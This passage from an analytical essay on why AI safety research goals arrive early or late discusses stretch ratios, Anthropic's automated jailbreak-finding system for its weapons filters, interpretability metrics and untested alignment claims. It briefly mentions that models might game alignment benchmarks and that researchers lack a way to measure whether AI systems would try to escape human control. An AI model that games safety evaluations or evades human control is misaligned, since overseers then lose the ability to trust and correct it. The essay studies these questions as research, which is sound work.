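A shared dependency would leave a distinctive pattern in the dates. Suppose that in 2022 researchers forecast three methods for 2024, 2026 and 2028. If everything takes 1.5 times as long as planned, the methods will arrive in 2025, 2028 and 2031. If all three instead depend on a model that comes out in 2026, they will all arrive that year, with stretch ratios (actual time divided by forecast time) of 2, 1 and 0.7. The model's release would then make the first method two years late and the last two years early.

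One dated goal that Anthropic met early fits this pattern. The company runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. On 19 February 2026 it set a goal of developing an in-house method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the programme's participants together. It had "moderate confidence" of doing this by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October with an automated system. That gives a stretch ratio of about 0.7.

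Anthropic assessed its own work, and the goal was to find weaknesses, which is easier than removing them. The result is also consistent with the revenue claim, because the company needs strong filters to sell its best models. Still, it is a clear counterexample to the idea that safety goals are always met late.

Formal verification of software may be another case. One project on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page is titled "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale". ARIA also cited better models as its reason for dropping its machine-learning award.

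Several techniques arrived close together in 2026, including automated alignment research on small problems and tools that put activations into words. But demand for safety also rose sharply that year, so the timing alone isn't enough to show that better models were the cause.

If this explanation is right, the errors in safety forecasts should match the errors in capability forecasts. AI improved at mathematics faster than most forecasters expected, and AI-written proofs also arrived early. Robust image classifiers benefited much less from better language models and remained late.

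### When nobody agrees what success is

Some techniques can't be judged early or late because nobody has agreed on a test for them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have not agreed how to measure whether more powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra finds most of the companies' claims too high-level and imprecise for an outsider to verify or disprove. She wants them to produce much more concrete evidence before anyone tries to audit it.

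Interpretability researchers have had trouble interpreting their own measurements. Google DeepMind's team reduced the reconstruction error of its sparse autoencoders, but could not say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be. A perfect score would have been an excellent result, but it was never likely. The team studied autoencoders to find out whether they could make any given activation understandable. Six months after an influential early paper on autoencoders, it had learned little about that question.

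Testing methods on practical tasks gives a clearer answer, but perhaps to a different question. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the field measures progress in two ways, by how well a method explains a model and by how well it changes the model's behaviour, and that the second measure is displacing the first. A simple probe might be the best method for detecting harmful requests while explaining almost nothing. Whether that counts as delivering depends on whether someone wanted detection or an explanation.

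Anthropic's bug bounty goal avoided this problem by specifying what it had to outperform. Goals with such clear tests are probably also easier to reach, so a record that includes only them may overstate how often safety research arrives on time.

### Which explanation fits which technique?

The table shows how well each explanation fits the four families of technique.

| Explanation | Interpretability | Formal verification | Scalable oversight | Adversarial robustness |
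|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Plausible for the 2027 goal | Unclear, since ARIA changed course early | Plausible for OpenAI's four-year plan | Weak for images, where outsiders were too hopeful |
| Advocacy | Possible | Possible | Possible | Weak, since DARPA stressed the difficulty |
| Difficulty | Strong for complete explanations | Strong for models of the physical world | Strong for work that people can't check | Strong |
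| Moving target | Strong | Strong for neural networks, weak for ordinary software | Strong | Weak for images, stronger for AI agents |
| Dependence on capabilities | Partial | Strong for software proofs | Strong | Partial, through automated attackers |
| No agreed test | Strong | Weak, except for choosing specifications | Strong | Weak for images |

For most techniques, the delay has more than one plausible explanation, but some tests that take fairly little effort could distinguish between them. Researchers could try today's methods on the models that were current at the time of the forecast. If the methods work on those models, the delay came from newer models making the problem harder. But if, for example, Anthropic's 2026 tools still can't find most problems in a model from early 2025, newer models don't explain the delay.

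Separating honest optimism from advocacy requires estimates that nobody has a reason to slant. When a laboratory announces a target date, it could ask its researchers to say anonymously when they expect to finish. If most of them expect to finish by the target date and the work runs late, they fell for the planning fallacy. If most of them expect to finish much later, the laboratory chose the date for some reason other than their forecasts. The target would still be honest if the laboratory presented it as a goal and not a forecast.

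Difficulty and missing revenue are the hardest two explanations to tell apart, because outsiders see the same lack of progress whether nobody funds a technique or nobody can build it. The best test would be for a funder to choose several unprofitable techniques at a similar stage, give large grants to a random half of them, and compare their progress over the next few years. The grants would need to cover computing power as well as salaries. All the teams would also need access to the same AI models, since a better model released partway through might otherwise help one group more than the other.
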